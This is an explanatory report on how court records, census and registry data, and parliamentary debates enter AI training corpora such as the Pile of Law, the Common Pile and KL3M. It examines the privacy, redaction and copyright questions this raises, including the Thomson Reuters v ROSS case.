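# Public administrative records as training data for general-purpose AI models

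## How public records become training data

Developers train general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text. Some of that text comes from governments. Courts publish judgments, parliaments publish transcripts of debates, statistical offices publish census files, and registries publish lists of voters, companies and landowners. Many of these documents name people, or describe them closely enough that a neighbour would recognise them. The officials who released the documents mostly wanted to let citizens watch judges and ministers at work or let researchers study the population, and they rarely had language models in mind.

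An administrative record is a record that a public body makes in doing its work, such as a judgment, a debate transcript, a census return or an entry in a register. Definitions differ on whether to include census returns. *What is administrative data?*, an explainer from ADR UK, a British programme that opens government data to researchers, includes the census along with the courts and electoral registers. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Data at the U.S. Census Bureau* (2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes census returns, covering only data that agencies did not generally collect in order to produce statistics. The wider definition is more useful for AI training because the software that copies web pages takes a census file and a court list in the same way.

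### What "public" can mean

People use "public" to describe three kinds of access to records, which causes a good deal of confusion. An office may show a record to anyone who asks in person, a website may let anyone look up one case or name at a time, or anyone may be able to download the whole set in bulk. When the publisher of a bulk download also grants everyone a standard licence to reuse the files, they are usually called open data.

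In its *Model Policy for Access to Court Records in Canada* (2005), the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, wanted judgments online for everyone where the technology allowed. But it wanted the public to read full case files, including their medical reports and unproven allegations, only at the courthouse. Bulk access would need a special agreement with the court.

These conditions differ in how much effort it takes to copy the records. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 files and a clerk needs twenty minutes to fetch and copy each one. Copying them all takes about 33,000 hours, or roughly seventeen working years. A script that requests one page per second from the registry's website finishes in about 28 hours. So a website that shows one record at a time is much closer to a bulk download than it looks. *Public Access to Court Records* (2002), by two associations of US state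 court leaders, the Conference of Chief Justices and the Conference of State Court Administrators, noted that many states allowed access to one case at a time while refusing bulk copies, and that automated queries could assemble the bulk copy anyway. It therefore proposed allowing bulk distribution of records that were already publicly accessible.

That was realistic, and it has another advantage. A court that hands over a file can attach conditions, whereas someone who scrapes the records has signed no agreement. The Conference of State Court Administrators' *Court Data* (2019) accordingly treats court documents as public records but maintains that courts may control how they release the data. Demand has grown since 2002, and the Canadian Judicial Council's *Model Definition of Judicial Information* (2020) lists artificial intelligence among the causes of more sophisticated requests for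 bulk access.

### Practical obscurity

For most of the history of public records, the effort needed to find them gave them a lot of protection, which lawyers call practical obscurity. Bailey and Burkell, in volume 48 of the *Ottawa Law Review*, describe Canadian court files as presumptively open but mostly unread, because few people will bother to visit a court office.

The phrase owes much of its standing to the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A television correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's "rap sheet", its summary of any arrests and convictions. The FBI kept such summaries on more than 24 million people. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose because arrests and convictions are already public events. The justices disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records scattered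 over courthouses, county archives and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". On this view, compiling scattered facts affects privacy even when no single fact is new. The same thing happened to US voter rolls when a website let anyone search most states' voters by name, as 404 Media's *Voted in America?* reported. But the 1989 ruling concerned what a federal agency must release on request, and it did not limit private companies that compile the same facts themselves.

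One can object that nobody chose practical obscurity. It existed only because records were on paper, and it was unfair, since a credit agency could pay people to copy files all day while a small newspaper could not. The National Center for State Courts (2017), a US organisation that advises courts, firmly rejected strategies that rely on it, though some members of its own focus group disagreed. The Canadian Judicial Council argued that obscurity was valuable because it kept out uses unrelated to holding judges to account, such as stalking, identity theft and commercial data mining. It concluded that courts should restrict access where such uses pose a serious risk, rather than preserve the inconvenience of paper.

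This is sensible up to a point, but it depends on sorting users by purpose, and model training is hard to classify. A developer who copies a million judgments wants them as text, just like recipes and football reports, and is not looking for Charles Medico or anybody else.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the court dismissed the", a partly trained model might give "appeal" a probability of 0.5. The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure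 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

A model's pretraining corpus is the text it is first trained on. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hubble* how they prepared one for a family of research models. They began with a filtered and deduplicated selection from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and turned it into more than 500 billion tokens. Their software then shuffled the documents, joined them end to end with a marker between them, and cut the result into fixed-length sequences. Commercial models use far more text; Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

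A judgment normally enters the training data as bare text, without the web address it came from or the page that lists later corrections. It can also be split between training sequences, so that the model never processes a warning at the top together with a name further down.

After training, all that remains of the corpus inside the model is its weights, which contain no row for a particular person that an engineer could find and delete. Many chatbots also fetch web pages while they compose an answer, and Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, treat retrieved material as a separate type of data. If a court corrects its website, a chatbot that looks up the page can use the correction, but the model's weights don't change.

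### One judgment on three routes

In an invented case, *Dorn v Halloway Care*, an employment court rules that a care home unfairly dismissed Anna Dorn, a night nurse. The judgment describes her depression. It also contains two mistakes. A clerk has left in the surname of a resident, Mr Field, despite the judge's order to keep him anonymous, and paragraph 31 states that Dorn altered a medication log when the judge meant a colleague, Ms Doran. Nine days later the court replaces the judgment with a corrected version. The court's website allows reuse if users credit the court, keep their copies current and do not try to identify anonymous people.

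**Official bulk files.** The court exports all its judgments once a month. This month's export happens on day six, and a developer downloads it. The next export has the right text, but the developer already has a copy and no particular reason to download another. The Conference of Chief Justices and Conference of State Court Administrators warned in 2002 that a bulk file is a snapshot of a changing database, and that copies beyond the court's control will come to hold information the court has removed. They were especially worried about expungement, the legal erasure of a conviction, which may be impossible to carry out once the conviction is in somebody else's database. They added that a court's systems may be unable to separate restricted from public information when they produce the file, in which case a redaction that works on the website is missing from the export from the start.

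The loss of the licence is less noticeable. It is on the download page, and the developer's software reads only the judgments. Still, the court has the most control over this route, because it can know who took a copy. The Canadian policy would have bulk users who republish the information check it regularly against the source. Such checks can correct a database, but they don't change a model that has already finished training.

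**Third-party copies in a web crawl.** A web crawl is an automated copy of a large share of public web pages. Suppose a commercial legal site copies the judgment on day two, and Common Crawl's software visits that site on day five. AI companies use Common Crawl's archive to train chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The court could have used a robots.txt file, a set of instructions that compliant crawlers follow, to ask crawlers to stay off its own pages. The Canadian Judicial Council recommended this in 2005, partly because a search engine's stored copy can remain available after the court withdraws the judgment. But the court's file has no effect on the commercial site.

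If the legal site now posts the corrected text, the old page will still be in Common Crawl's archive. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's director, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. On request, it leaves a web address out of later crawls and hides it from its search tools, but anyone who works from the older files still gets Mr Field's name and the false sentence about the log.

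Corrections and conditions of use can also be lost as records are turned into training data. If a corpus contains both the original and corrected versions of a record, deduplication software may keep only one, without checking which is accurate. A correction note at the foot of a very long page can be cut off, because Common Crawl truncated pages at one mebibyte until March 2025 and now truncates them at five. Common Crawl also acknowledges that many of its downstream users do not know about the legal notices it has received.

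**Specialist collections.** Researchers and public projects also gather records of a particular type, clean them and release them as training datasets. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) did this for American legal and administrative text in *Pile of Law*, and warned that public material may contain sensitive passages that officials missed. Compilers of such collections at least look at the sources and can add protection. For the Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which includes court rulings and parliamentary papers, the compilers used software to replace personal information and then checked 100 documents by hand. They found no misses but acknowledged that some might remain. If the 100 documents were a random sample, this result is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with misses in up to about 3 percent of all documents, or 30,000 in a collection of a million.

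In the invented case, the software replaces "Anna Dorn" every time but misses "Field", which is also an ordinary word. The compilers then release the collection under their own licence, and the court's condition about anonymous people carries over only if they copy it into that licence. Scientists want a dataset to stay unchanged so that others can repeat their experiments, but this also leaves its errors uncorrected.

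### Four risks

A model has memorized a passage or record if it has stored it well enough to reproduce it, and getting the model to reproduce it is called extraction. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tests for memorization by giving a model the text that came before a personal detail in the original document and checking whether the model outputs the detail exactly. For example, a model that receives the opening of a paragraph about Dorn's health and continues with her diagnosis, word for word, has memorized the diagnosis.

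Re-identification means finding out who a record without names is about. If the corrected judgment calls Mr Field "R", a retired lighthouse keeper of 91 in a named village, anyone in the village knows who he is. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly noted that former classmates might recognise the subjects of a military academy's disciplinary reports even with the names struck out. Replacing a name with an initial while the court keeps the original is pseudonymization. Anonymization is stricter because it requires that nobody can reasonably identify the person, and calling Mr Field "R" does not meet that requirement.

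A model may also infer facts that no document states. For example, it might conclude that Dorn was pregnant because the judgment mentions that she moved away from heavy lifting in May and began a long leave in October. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish this from aggregation, where a system collects facts that people stated on many sites. Aggregation raises the same problem as the rap sheet. Inference is a problem even for someone whose records contain nothing sensitive, and a wrong guess can also do harm.

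A model can also make false statements about a real person. When asked about Anna Dorn, a chatbot generates the false claim that a court convicted her of stealing drugs. No record contains this claim, but her name appears near "court", "nurse" and "medication". If the chatbot had repeated the original paragraph 31 instead, it would have accurately reproduced the court's own mistake. A corrected corpus would have prevented that repetition, but it would not rule out the invented conviction. Similar confusion occurred before AI, and the FBI's rap sheets sometimes included information about other people with similar names.

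### Why consent fits badly

Discussions of privacy often begin by asking whether the person agreed, but for administrative records that question tends to have no good answer. The law requires people to fill in the census. Someone who wants to vote has to go on the electoral register, and a nurse who wants redress for her dismissal may have to tell a court about her illness. Mr Field was not even a party to the case. This lack of choice is also why administrative data have such good coverage. ADR UK presents it as a strength that they cover everyone who comes into contact with public services, whereas surveys depend on people choosing to take part.

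The U.S. Supreme Court, quoting one of its earlier decisions, observed that governments must keep personal information to administer taxes, benefits, public health and criminal justice, and that the right to collect it typically comes with a duty to avoid unwarranted disclosure. That duty falls on whoever keeps the record, regardless of what the person it describes agreed to.

It would not help much either if courts began asking for consent. Halloway Care could refuse to let anyone publish the judgment it lost, as could every convicted fraudster, and the public would have no way to check what judges do. European data protection law treats consent as only one of several possible legal bases for using personal data. The Canadian Judicial Council settled for notice, saying that courts should tell people at the outset, perhaps in a brochure, how widely their information will circulate. But notice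 covers only the uses that a court can foresee. A brochure from 2005 could have warned litigants about search engines but not about language models. That difference matters to people, who still have expectations of privacy about public information when somebody repurposes it for training, as Wei and colleagues note.

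## The Pile of Law: American court and agency records collected for training

In 2022, Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University assembled the Pile of Law, about 256 gigabytes of mostly American legal and administrative text. They intended it partly as training data and partly as evidence of how courts and agencies decide when to name someone, since the dataset records many such decisions. Courts and agencies were deciding what to disclose about the people in their files long before language models existed, and Henderson and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt those decisions instead of inventing their own rules for what to leave out of training data.

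### What the collection contains

The Pile of Law draws on 35 sources and holds roughly 10 million documents, or 30 billion words. More than half of it by size, about 149 gigabytes, comes from CourtListener, a free website for American case law. This material includes about 4.5 million opinions, in which judges explain their decisions, and about 2 million other court documents, such as the parties' written arguments, interim rulings and exhibits. The dataset also includes transcripts of congressional hearings since 1965, English-language debates of the European Parliament, contracts, tax rulings, and posts from two Reddit forums about legal problems.

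Some of the agency records are very personal. The collection includes about 840,000 decisions by the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who want more disability benefits than the government has granted. Nearly all of the decisions discuss how severe a veteran's disability is or whether military service caused it, so they are largely medical histories, though the Board removes personal identifiers from decisions on appeals since 1992.

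### The argument for borrowing the courts' rules

Henderson and colleagues found that none of the developers of five well-known training datasets and models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, had explicitly filtered out sensitive personal information. The developers had removed duplicates, low-quality pages and sometimes offensive language. By contrast, judges, legislators and officials had argued over privacy for decades, mostly in public, and had recorded their decisions. Henderson and colleagues concluded that each part of their collection had already passed through a privacy filter, and that developers could apply similar filters to other text.

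People who file documents in US federal courts must leave out or shorten birth dates, Social Security and taxpayer numbers, financial account numbers and the names of children. In criminal cases they must also leave out home addresses. Adults' names stay in, along with nearly everything else about the dispute, unless a judge seals the case or allows a pseudonym. Courts generally allow pseudonyms for people who allege they were sexually assaulted.

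The ban on birth dates applies even when the date is already public elsewhere. The courts' rule implies that republishing a fact is a separate decision. This is a useful precedent because developers who scrape the web can easily assume that a public page needs no further thought.

Other legal systems set different limits. The table summarises the rules that Henderson and colleagues reported in 2022, some of which may have changed since.

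| Publisher | Ordinary civil cases | Criminal cases | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Names and details public, without birth dates, identity numbers or account numbers | Defendants' names public, without birth dates, identity numbers or addresses | Criminal records confidential; names shortened in civil cases |
| US agencies | Most identifying details left out | Not applicable | No specific statute, but more protection in practice |
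| German courts | All identifying details left out | Most records erased automatically after a set time | No public access to criminal records |
| Chinese courts | Names and details public, except in certain classes of case | Names and details public as of 2016 | Criminal records exempt from disclosure |
| Canadian courts | Names and details public, with rare sealing | Public, but open to sealing after a period of good behaviour | Criminal records always confidential |

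The small overlap covers children's names, birth dates, and identity and account numbers, which Henderson and colleagues advise developers to remove from almost any training data. The countries disagree on adults' names, which matter much more to most people. For example, a German court would leave out the name of a man who sued his landlord, while an American court would publish it.

Because American courts favour openness the most, the compilers offer the American rules only as a minimum. They state that legal rules are not necessarily optimal, and that a developer who wants every name removed could follow the German practice instead. This makes the proposal modest and fairly easy to accept, but it leaves the developer with the hardest choice, which is whose rules to follow when training one model that may serve users in all four countries.

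### Three experiments on when to name someone

Software can find most Social Security numbers by their pattern, but deciding whether to name an adult takes more judgment. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to make that judgment from past decisions.

The Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions under the applicant's full name and others under initials, such as "Matter of A-B-C-". The researchers split these decisions into paragraphs, masked every reference to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict which paragraphs came from decisions that used initials. The model reached an F1 score of about 80 percent on paragraphs set aside for checking.

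F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's flagged paragraphs that it flagged correctly. Recall, *R*, is the share of paragraphs it should have flagged that it did flag. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either measure is low. Suppose 1,000 paragraphs come from cases with initials, and the model flags 1,000 paragraphs, 800 of them correctly. Then *P*, *R* and F1 are all 80 percent, and the model has missed 200 paragraphs.

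How impressive this result is depends on how common initials are. If half of all paragraphs came from cases that used initials, a program that flagged every paragraph would score 67 percent. For privacy, misses matter most, because a name left in one paragraph identifies the person in all the others.

To check what the model was responding to, the researchers took short biographies with the names and pronouns removed and added an opening sentence saying, for example, that the person was seeking asylum or had committed a violent crime. Mentions of asylum or torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, and mentions of crimes made it less likely. Federal regulations restrict disclosure of asylum and torture claims and permit it for criminal proceedings, so the model had learned something close to the written rule. A separate analysis of individual words picked out terms about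 asylum and mental competency, but also a lot of general legal vocabulary, which the researchers took as a sign that other differences between the cases were still affecting the result.

American courts use "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" for a woman whose name they are keeping out of the record. The second experiment used PoL-BERT, which the researchers had trained on a 30-gigabyte sample of the Pile of Law. It is a version of BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The researchers took about 500 paragraphs containing one of these pseudonyms from court opinions and made 100 versions of each sentence, replacing the pseudonym with ordinary names drawn according to how common they were in the 1990 US census. For each model, they then measured how much more probable "Jane Doe" was than an ordinary name.

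PoL-BERT scored "Jane Doe" about 3 points higher than a standard BERT model. The score is a sum of log probabilities, so 3 points is a factor of about 20 if the logarithms are natural. PoL-BERT also slightly favoured "Jane Doe" in ordinary biographies, where nobody needs a pseudonym, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that.

The Pile of Law paper suggests that training on legal text teaches a model when a pseudonym is appropriate. That may be true, but the biographies are a weak comparison because they differ from court opinions in style as well as in sensitivity. A model could do well on this test by learning that "Jane Doe" appears in legal prose. Court paragraphs that use a woman's real name would have been a better control.

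The last experiment compared the veterans' decisions with about 28,000 decisions of the Employees' Compensation Appeals Board, a Department of Labor body that hears appeals over workplace injuries. Both bodies assess people's disabilities. The researchers ran both sets of decisions through software built to remove patients' details from clinical notes under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which binds neither body. The software flagged something in virtually every decision, including dates in 99 percent of them. It found names of medical facilities in 96 percent of the veterans' decisions and all of the workers' decisions, but a doctor's name in only 0.36 percent of the veterans' decisions, compared with about 26 percent of the workers' decisions.

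Henderson and colleagues attribute the gap to the public interest in monitoring doctors. They say fraud by doctors is more common in workers' compensation, while the veterans' board relies on government doctors. This is plausible, though the counts can't rule out a simpler explanation, such as different drafting habits at the two bodies. The experiment does show that rules from one setting can work badly in another. Running the clinical software over the whole collection would delete dates from almost every disability decision, and readers need those dates to work out whether an injury happened during military service.

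It is less clear that training on the collection produces a better legal model. On CaseHOLD, a legal reasoning test, PoL-BERT scored 75.0 after tuning, compared with 71.3 for the standard model and 78.5 for a smaller model trained only on case law. The researchers suspected that they had not trained PoL-BERT for long enough.

### Rules written for human readers

The main weakness of the argument is that officials wrote these rules for a reader who opens one document at a time. Removing a Social Security number keeps that reader from using it to open a bank account, but it doesn't stop a person or program that holds millions of opinions from connecting a woman's bankruptcy with her injury claim and her dispute with an employer. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised this problem of compilation in a case about the FBI's rap sheets.

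The best evidence for this objection is in the collection itself. In August 2006, though no law required it, the Department of Labor stopped referring directly to claimants by name in the injury decisions it posts online. According to the policy, which Henderson and colleagues quote, some claimants had complained that their cases were too easy to find on the internet. The department had already weighed openness against privacy, but had to do so again when access became easier. Rules set in the age of search engines may now need reconsidering too, and a model that learns from old redactions will learn the rules behind them.

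Henderson and colleagues anticipated some of this. They concede that a reader might identify someone from the details in a pseudonymous case, but reply that litigants still get exactly the protection the law gives them. They also argue that people in federal lawsuits have ample notice that their names will become public. However, that notice does not cover the use of court records for training.

"Pile of Law" gives a better answer to why more personal information was not removed. Automatic redaction makes mistakes, and some courts ask anyone who reproduces their documents to take care that the copies are accurate and current. Lawyers also use names to refer to the law. Without names, a sentence about what Justice Warren wrote in *Brown*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, would no longer identify the case or the judge. This is a good reason to keep the names of famous cases, but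 a much weaker one for keeping a bystander's name in an exhibit that nobody will cite.

The compilers therefore left the text largely as they found it. They checked it for Social Security numbers and tried to keep search engines from indexing it. They ask anyone who wants a document taken out to first have the original source remove or change it, and then notify them so they can update their copy. If the source refuses and the material is especially harmful, they will consider the request case by case. Since most of the text came from CourtListener, removal depends largely on how that site handles such requests.

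### CourtListener and the Caselaw Access Project

CourtListener belongs to Free Law Project, an American nonprofit that wants court records to be free for everyone. Under its *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last revised in July 2026, anyone can ask the site to hide a case from search engines, and it will generally agree. A person needs a court order to get a document deleted or redacted. Free Law Project (2018) explained that it did not think it should act as an unofficial court that decides whose records disappear.

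Hiding a case from search engines is a clever compromise for human readers. A prospective employer who searches for an applicant's name won't find the old lawsuit, while a lawyer who knows the case can still read it. This restores some of the practical obscurity that paper files once had. But the document stays in the database, and according to Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data*, each bulk file contains everything in the database when the file is generated. A hidden case should therefore still be in the next bulk file. A developer who trains on that file also gets the case, and the person who asked for privacy has no reason to suspect it.

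The other large source is the Caselaw Access Project, for which Harvard Law School's library scanned its printed volumes of American case law. Library Innovation Lab's *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024) puts the collection at 6 million cases, covering almost all precedential American law, and dates its website to 2018. Companies could not freely use the collection at first. Harvard had partnered with Ravel Law, a legal technology company, and LawSites' *Event Tomorrow Marks the End of Commercial Restrictions* (2024) explains that the legal publisher LexisNexis later controlled commercial use until March 2024. Companies that wanted to use the cases in their own products needed a licence from LexisNexis.

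Those limits ended on 1 March 2024 with the unrestricted release of nearly 7 million decisions. Ziegler, the project's former leader, celebrated the release in *The Caselaw Access Project* (2024). Compilers of openly licensed training corpora, who need text that companies may use, could now include the cases. Teraflop AI's *Caselaw Access Project and Harvard LIL* describes the AI company's support for releasing more than 6.6 million of the decisions. The restrictions had protected a publisher's investment, and ending them involved no new decision about the people in the cases.

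Free Law Project has since added Harvard's cases to CourtListener and now counts over 10 million opinions on the site. Harvard's data stop in 2018, so the nonprofit is scanning books published since then. It aimed to reach 2.5 million pages by autumn 2026, according to Price's *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (2026). It has also published embeddings for its case law, lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings. Anyone may download them, but each download costs the organisation about $200 in Amazon fees, according to Free Law Project's *Semantic Search API* (2025).

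Free Law Project's website shows OpenAI's logo among those of organisations that use its data services, but does not specify what data OpenAI received or how OpenAI used it. In August 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Gemini Enterprise for Legal, its AI product for lawyers, now integrates with CourtListener. Integration is generally easier to govern than training, because a product that looks up cases can pick up later redactions.

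The same month, Free Law Project published three AI policies, which cover staff who use AI tools, developers who build AI systems for the organisation, and volunteers (Gao, 2026, *Announcing Free Law Project's AI Policies*). Staff may not use tools that train on the organisation's data unless the tools offer a way to opt out. The announcement sets no comparable condition for outsiders who train models on the litigants' data in the court records. This is consistent with the nonprofit's mission to make the law free for all.

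### Who owns a published case

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a judge's opinion, so Free Law Project and Harvard could copy millions of them without asking the courts. But commercial databases usually add their own material to the opinions. Westlaw, the legal research service of Thomson Reuters, puts headnotes above each opinion. Its editors write these short statements of the points of law in the case and sort them by topic. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes and the topic system, but not in the opinions.

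Court files can also contain other people's work. Henderson and colleagues found entire books among the exhibits in a dispute over a Dr. Seuss parody, and suggested leaving such filings out when a model might generate competing books.

Copyright protects headnotes but not the court opinions below them, which contain more personal information. A headnote states a rule and only as many facts as the rule needs, while the opinion gives a fuller account that may include people's names, an illness or an argument with a manager. A developer who wants to avoid copyright trouble will discard the headnotes and keep the opinions.

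Copying headnotes can be expensive, as it was for ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for lawyers. Users typed in a question and got back relevant passages from about 10 million uncopyrighted opinions. To train the system, ROSS needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. It hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that the drafters labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" answer was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

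Thomson Reuters sued ROSS. The trial judge first left much of the case undecided, but he later revised his ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas 2025) and held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. For each one, the question in the memo closely matched the headnote and clearly differed from the text of the court opinion, so the drafters must have copied Westlaw. He also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

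On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes "possess a creative spark" and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

Critics think the court gave publishers too much. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) argued that single headnotes are not original enough for copyright. It also relied on merger, the doctrine that copyright does not cover wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also argues that the court got merger wrong. These objections have some merit because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow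 the court's language and to put accuracy first, which limits how inventive a headnote can be. But the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling differed in wording from the opinions, and the drafters had copied the headnotes' wording.

The ruling concerned a rival search tool that returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. The court emphasised this, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In April 2026, the same court had sided with UpCodes, a website that republished privately written technical standards after governments had made them part of their building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the judges found this was likely fair use because the site was telling people what the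 law is, and because the standards' owner had not proved that it lost business. Neither ruling stops a developer from training on court opinions.

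## Parliamentary debates in openly licensed corpora

Lawsuits like the one against ROSS have pushed some researchers to build training corpora only from text that anyone may reuse. Parliaments are an obvious source, since they want people to read and quote their debates, and some publish them under open licences. But debates also contain many stories about private people, and a licence to copy a speech does not give permission to use the medical history of someone mentioned in it.

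### From translation software to language models

Parliamentary debates first became popular training material because of their translations. The European Parliament's proceedings exist in many languages, so researchers could match a Danish sentence with its Greek version and train translation software on the pairs. Philipp Koehn compiled the Europarl collection for this purpose in 2005.

Europarl later became part of the Pile, an English-focused corpus of 825 gibibytes that the research group EleutherAI built for training language models. The copy that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Pile* covered 21 languages and the years 1996 to 2012. They removed most of the markup but kept the speakers' names, so a tag with one speaker's number, language and name became just "Pronk". They also considered the Congressional Record, the official record of the US Congress, but left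 it out because they found a large amount of extremely racist content in it.

The Pile also contained Books3, a set of books copied from a private file-sharing site, which a copyright complaint later forced offline. Several teams have since tried to show that developers can do without such material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of English text from 30 sources. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens from the French company PleIAs. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) presents 132 million documents, nearly all of them government publications or documents filed with a government body.

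| Corpus | Legislative text | All government and legal text | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Europarl, 0.7% of the training mix | About 10.5% of the training mix | No open licence required |
| Common Pile | UK debates, 2.4 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the training mix after repetition | About 8.5% of the training mix | Open Parliament Licence for UK debates, public domain for US documents |
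| Common Corpus | Europarl, not counted separately | 407 billion tokens, about 20% of the corpus | Public domain, according to its compilers |
| KL3M | US congressional hearings, not counted separately | Nearly all of 1.35 trillion tokens | Disclosure rules for company filings, public domain for most of the rest |

Parliamentary debates are a small part of all four corpora. Patents make up about half of the government text in Common Corpus, and company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission make up 72 percent of KL3M.

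The Common Pile includes Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, with House of Commons debates since 1918 and House of Lords debates since 1999. It also includes records from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and questions to the Mayor of London. After filtering, these records come to about 48,000 documents.

Kandpal and colleagues trained their main model on Hansard six times. They tested the quality of their larger sources by training a small model on each, but Hansard fell below their size threshold for testing, and they assumed that the smaller sources were good and repeated them. A second, longer training run used the whole mix about twice, so that model was trained on Hansard roughly twelve times. This matters for privacy because repetition makes memorization more likely, a risk they cite as a reason for removing near-duplicate documents from the corpus.

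### Why developers want debates

The first attraction of these records is that the rights look simple. Nobody owns the copyright in documents that US federal employees write as part of their jobs, while British parliamentary text is under copyright but Parliament licenses it to everyone. Bommarito and colleagues use this distinction to screen texts. They ask whether a text was free of copyright from the start, then whether it has since entered the public domain, and finally whether its licence allows commercial use and adaptation without awkward conditions. They reject Wikipedia at the last step because its licence requires people who adapt the text to share the result on the same terms.

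Compilers criticise one another's corpora. Bommarito and colleagues say that Common Corpus contains a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text, and Kandpal and colleagues object that it lacks full licence information for each document. Even lawyers find the licences confusing. The KL3M paper warns that the UK's Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis, but elsewhere treats it as an ordinary attribution licence and relies on it to include British legislation. These arguments are all about copyright and do not address the people the documents describe.

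Debates are also long, and professional editors have usually cleaned up the transcripts. Europarl documents in the Pile averaged 69 kibibytes, nearly twelve times the average for the whole corpus. The Common Pile keeps each parliamentary session in one document of about 50,000 tokens. In principle, a model can learn from these documents how a speaker answers an objection raised an hour earlier. But Kandpal and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which split a typical session into about a dozen pieces and removed most of this benefit.

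Common Corpus has 3.6 billion tokens of Maltese, a language with around half a million speakers, compared with 2.7 billion of Japanese and 2.2 billion of Chinese. This is probably because the European Union translates its laws into Maltese. Official documents, including translations, may be the best large source of text for small European languages.

### Can this text support a general-purpose model?

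Government text on its own seems to make a fairly poor general-purpose model. Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-weight models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora and averaged each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on KL3M came last with 36.2, compared with 37.6 for Common Corpus, 40.8 for their own filtered corpus, and 43.7 for FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages chosen without regard to copyright.

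The gap was largest on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. KL3M scored 29.9 and FineWeb 48.2, while guessing would score about 25. Other researchers have found that blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports help most on this test, and securities filings seldom contain similar material. Since company filings dominate KL3M, the result is weaker evidence about debates, which at least cover most of public life.

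Models trained on government text do much better when it is mixed with many other sources. The Common Pile combines it with research papers, computer code, Wikipedia and discussion forums. Comma v0.1-1T, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of this mix, averaged 54.7 over eleven tests. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama, trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text, averaged 53.4. Comma did better on school and university subjects and on coding, but worse on everyday common sense. Qwen3 8B, which had 36 times as much training data, scored 71.3, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger.

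Langlais and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on Common Corpus. It nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a grammar test covering many languages, scoring 0.797 to Gemma's 0.799, which fits the corpus's strength in languages. On XCOPA, which asks for the more likely of two causes or effects, it scored only 0.541, compared with 0.593 for Gemma and 0.5 for guessing.

Developers can train a respectable small model on openly licensed text, but it is unclear whether parliamentary debates contribute much. Kandpal and colleagues did not train a version of Comma without Hansard. There is no published evidence that leaving out Hansard's personal stories, or even all of Hansard, would make the model worse.

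### Private people in the legislative record

Members of parliament choose a public job, and readers need their names to hold them to account. These reasons for naming people don't apply in the same way to others in the record. Constituents who write to their representatives for help may find their letters quoted in a speech. Petitioners sign requests, sometimes about a dispute in their own street. Witnesses tell committees about an accident or a failed hospital, and some attend only because the committee summoned them.

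Bommarito and colleagues also turned some of the hearings in KL3M into conversations for the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer questions. A bereaved parent's testimony, for example, could be used to teach a model how to reply.

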